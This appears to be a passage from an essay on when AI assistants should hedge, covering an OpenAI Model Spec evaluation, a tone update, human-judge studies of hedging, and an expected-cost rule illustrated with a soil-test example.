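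OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as following the Model Spec. GPT-4o met that standard 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest of the six, 87%.

These scores provide little evidence about calibration, because the conversations cover 225 points of policy, with fewer than three conversations on each. Guo and Wolfe also give no separate scores for ChatGPT's selectable personalities, so we can't tell from their results whether choosing a quirkier one changes ChatGPT's accuracy or hedging.

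Researchers could also test this by comparing a model's answers to the same factual questions before and after an update to its tone. In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a "more measured" tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). This update would make an imperfect experiment because it also moved the most important information to the start of practical answers.

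### Whether hedging spoils the answer

A product designer might object that hedges bore users and bury useful answers. The Spec gives examples of hedging that hides something useful. In one, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the assistant breaks the rules if it says only that "it's hard to say". The preferred answer gives the reported and possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

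The training described above marks a score as unfaithful whether it is too high or too low, so it discourages hedging too much as well as too little. Human judges found the rewritten answers more helpful than those of an earlier method 95% of the time, and more natural 98% of the time. The earlier method tended to repeat the same hedges, though, and the judges didn't compare the answers with unhedged ones. The result shows that people prefer varied hedges to repetitive ones, but not whether they would prefer none.

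The Spec's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. For a decision about whether to check an answer first, this has a simple form. If p is the chance that the answer is right, and the check is reliable, checking pays when

cost of checking < (1 − p) × cost of acting on a wrong answer

Suppose a soil test costs the gardener £5, and the aluminium sulphate costs £30 and is wasted if the soil isn't to blame. If the assistant is 70% confident that the soil is to blame, the expected waste is 0.3 × £30 = £9, so the test is worth buying and the assistant should mention its doubt. At 90% confidence, the expected waste is only £3, so the assistant could leave out its doubt without changing what the gardener should do. If the treatment cost £300, the expected waste at 90% confidence would be £30, and the assistant should mention its doubt.

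Hedging only where it matters should also make each hedge easier to notice. It is harder to predict whether this would keep users from getting bored, since an "I think" that seems charming on the first day may be annoying after a month. A fair test would have people use a lively assistant for several weeks, with accurate hedges for some and none for others, and record how often they came back and how many wrong answers they acted on.
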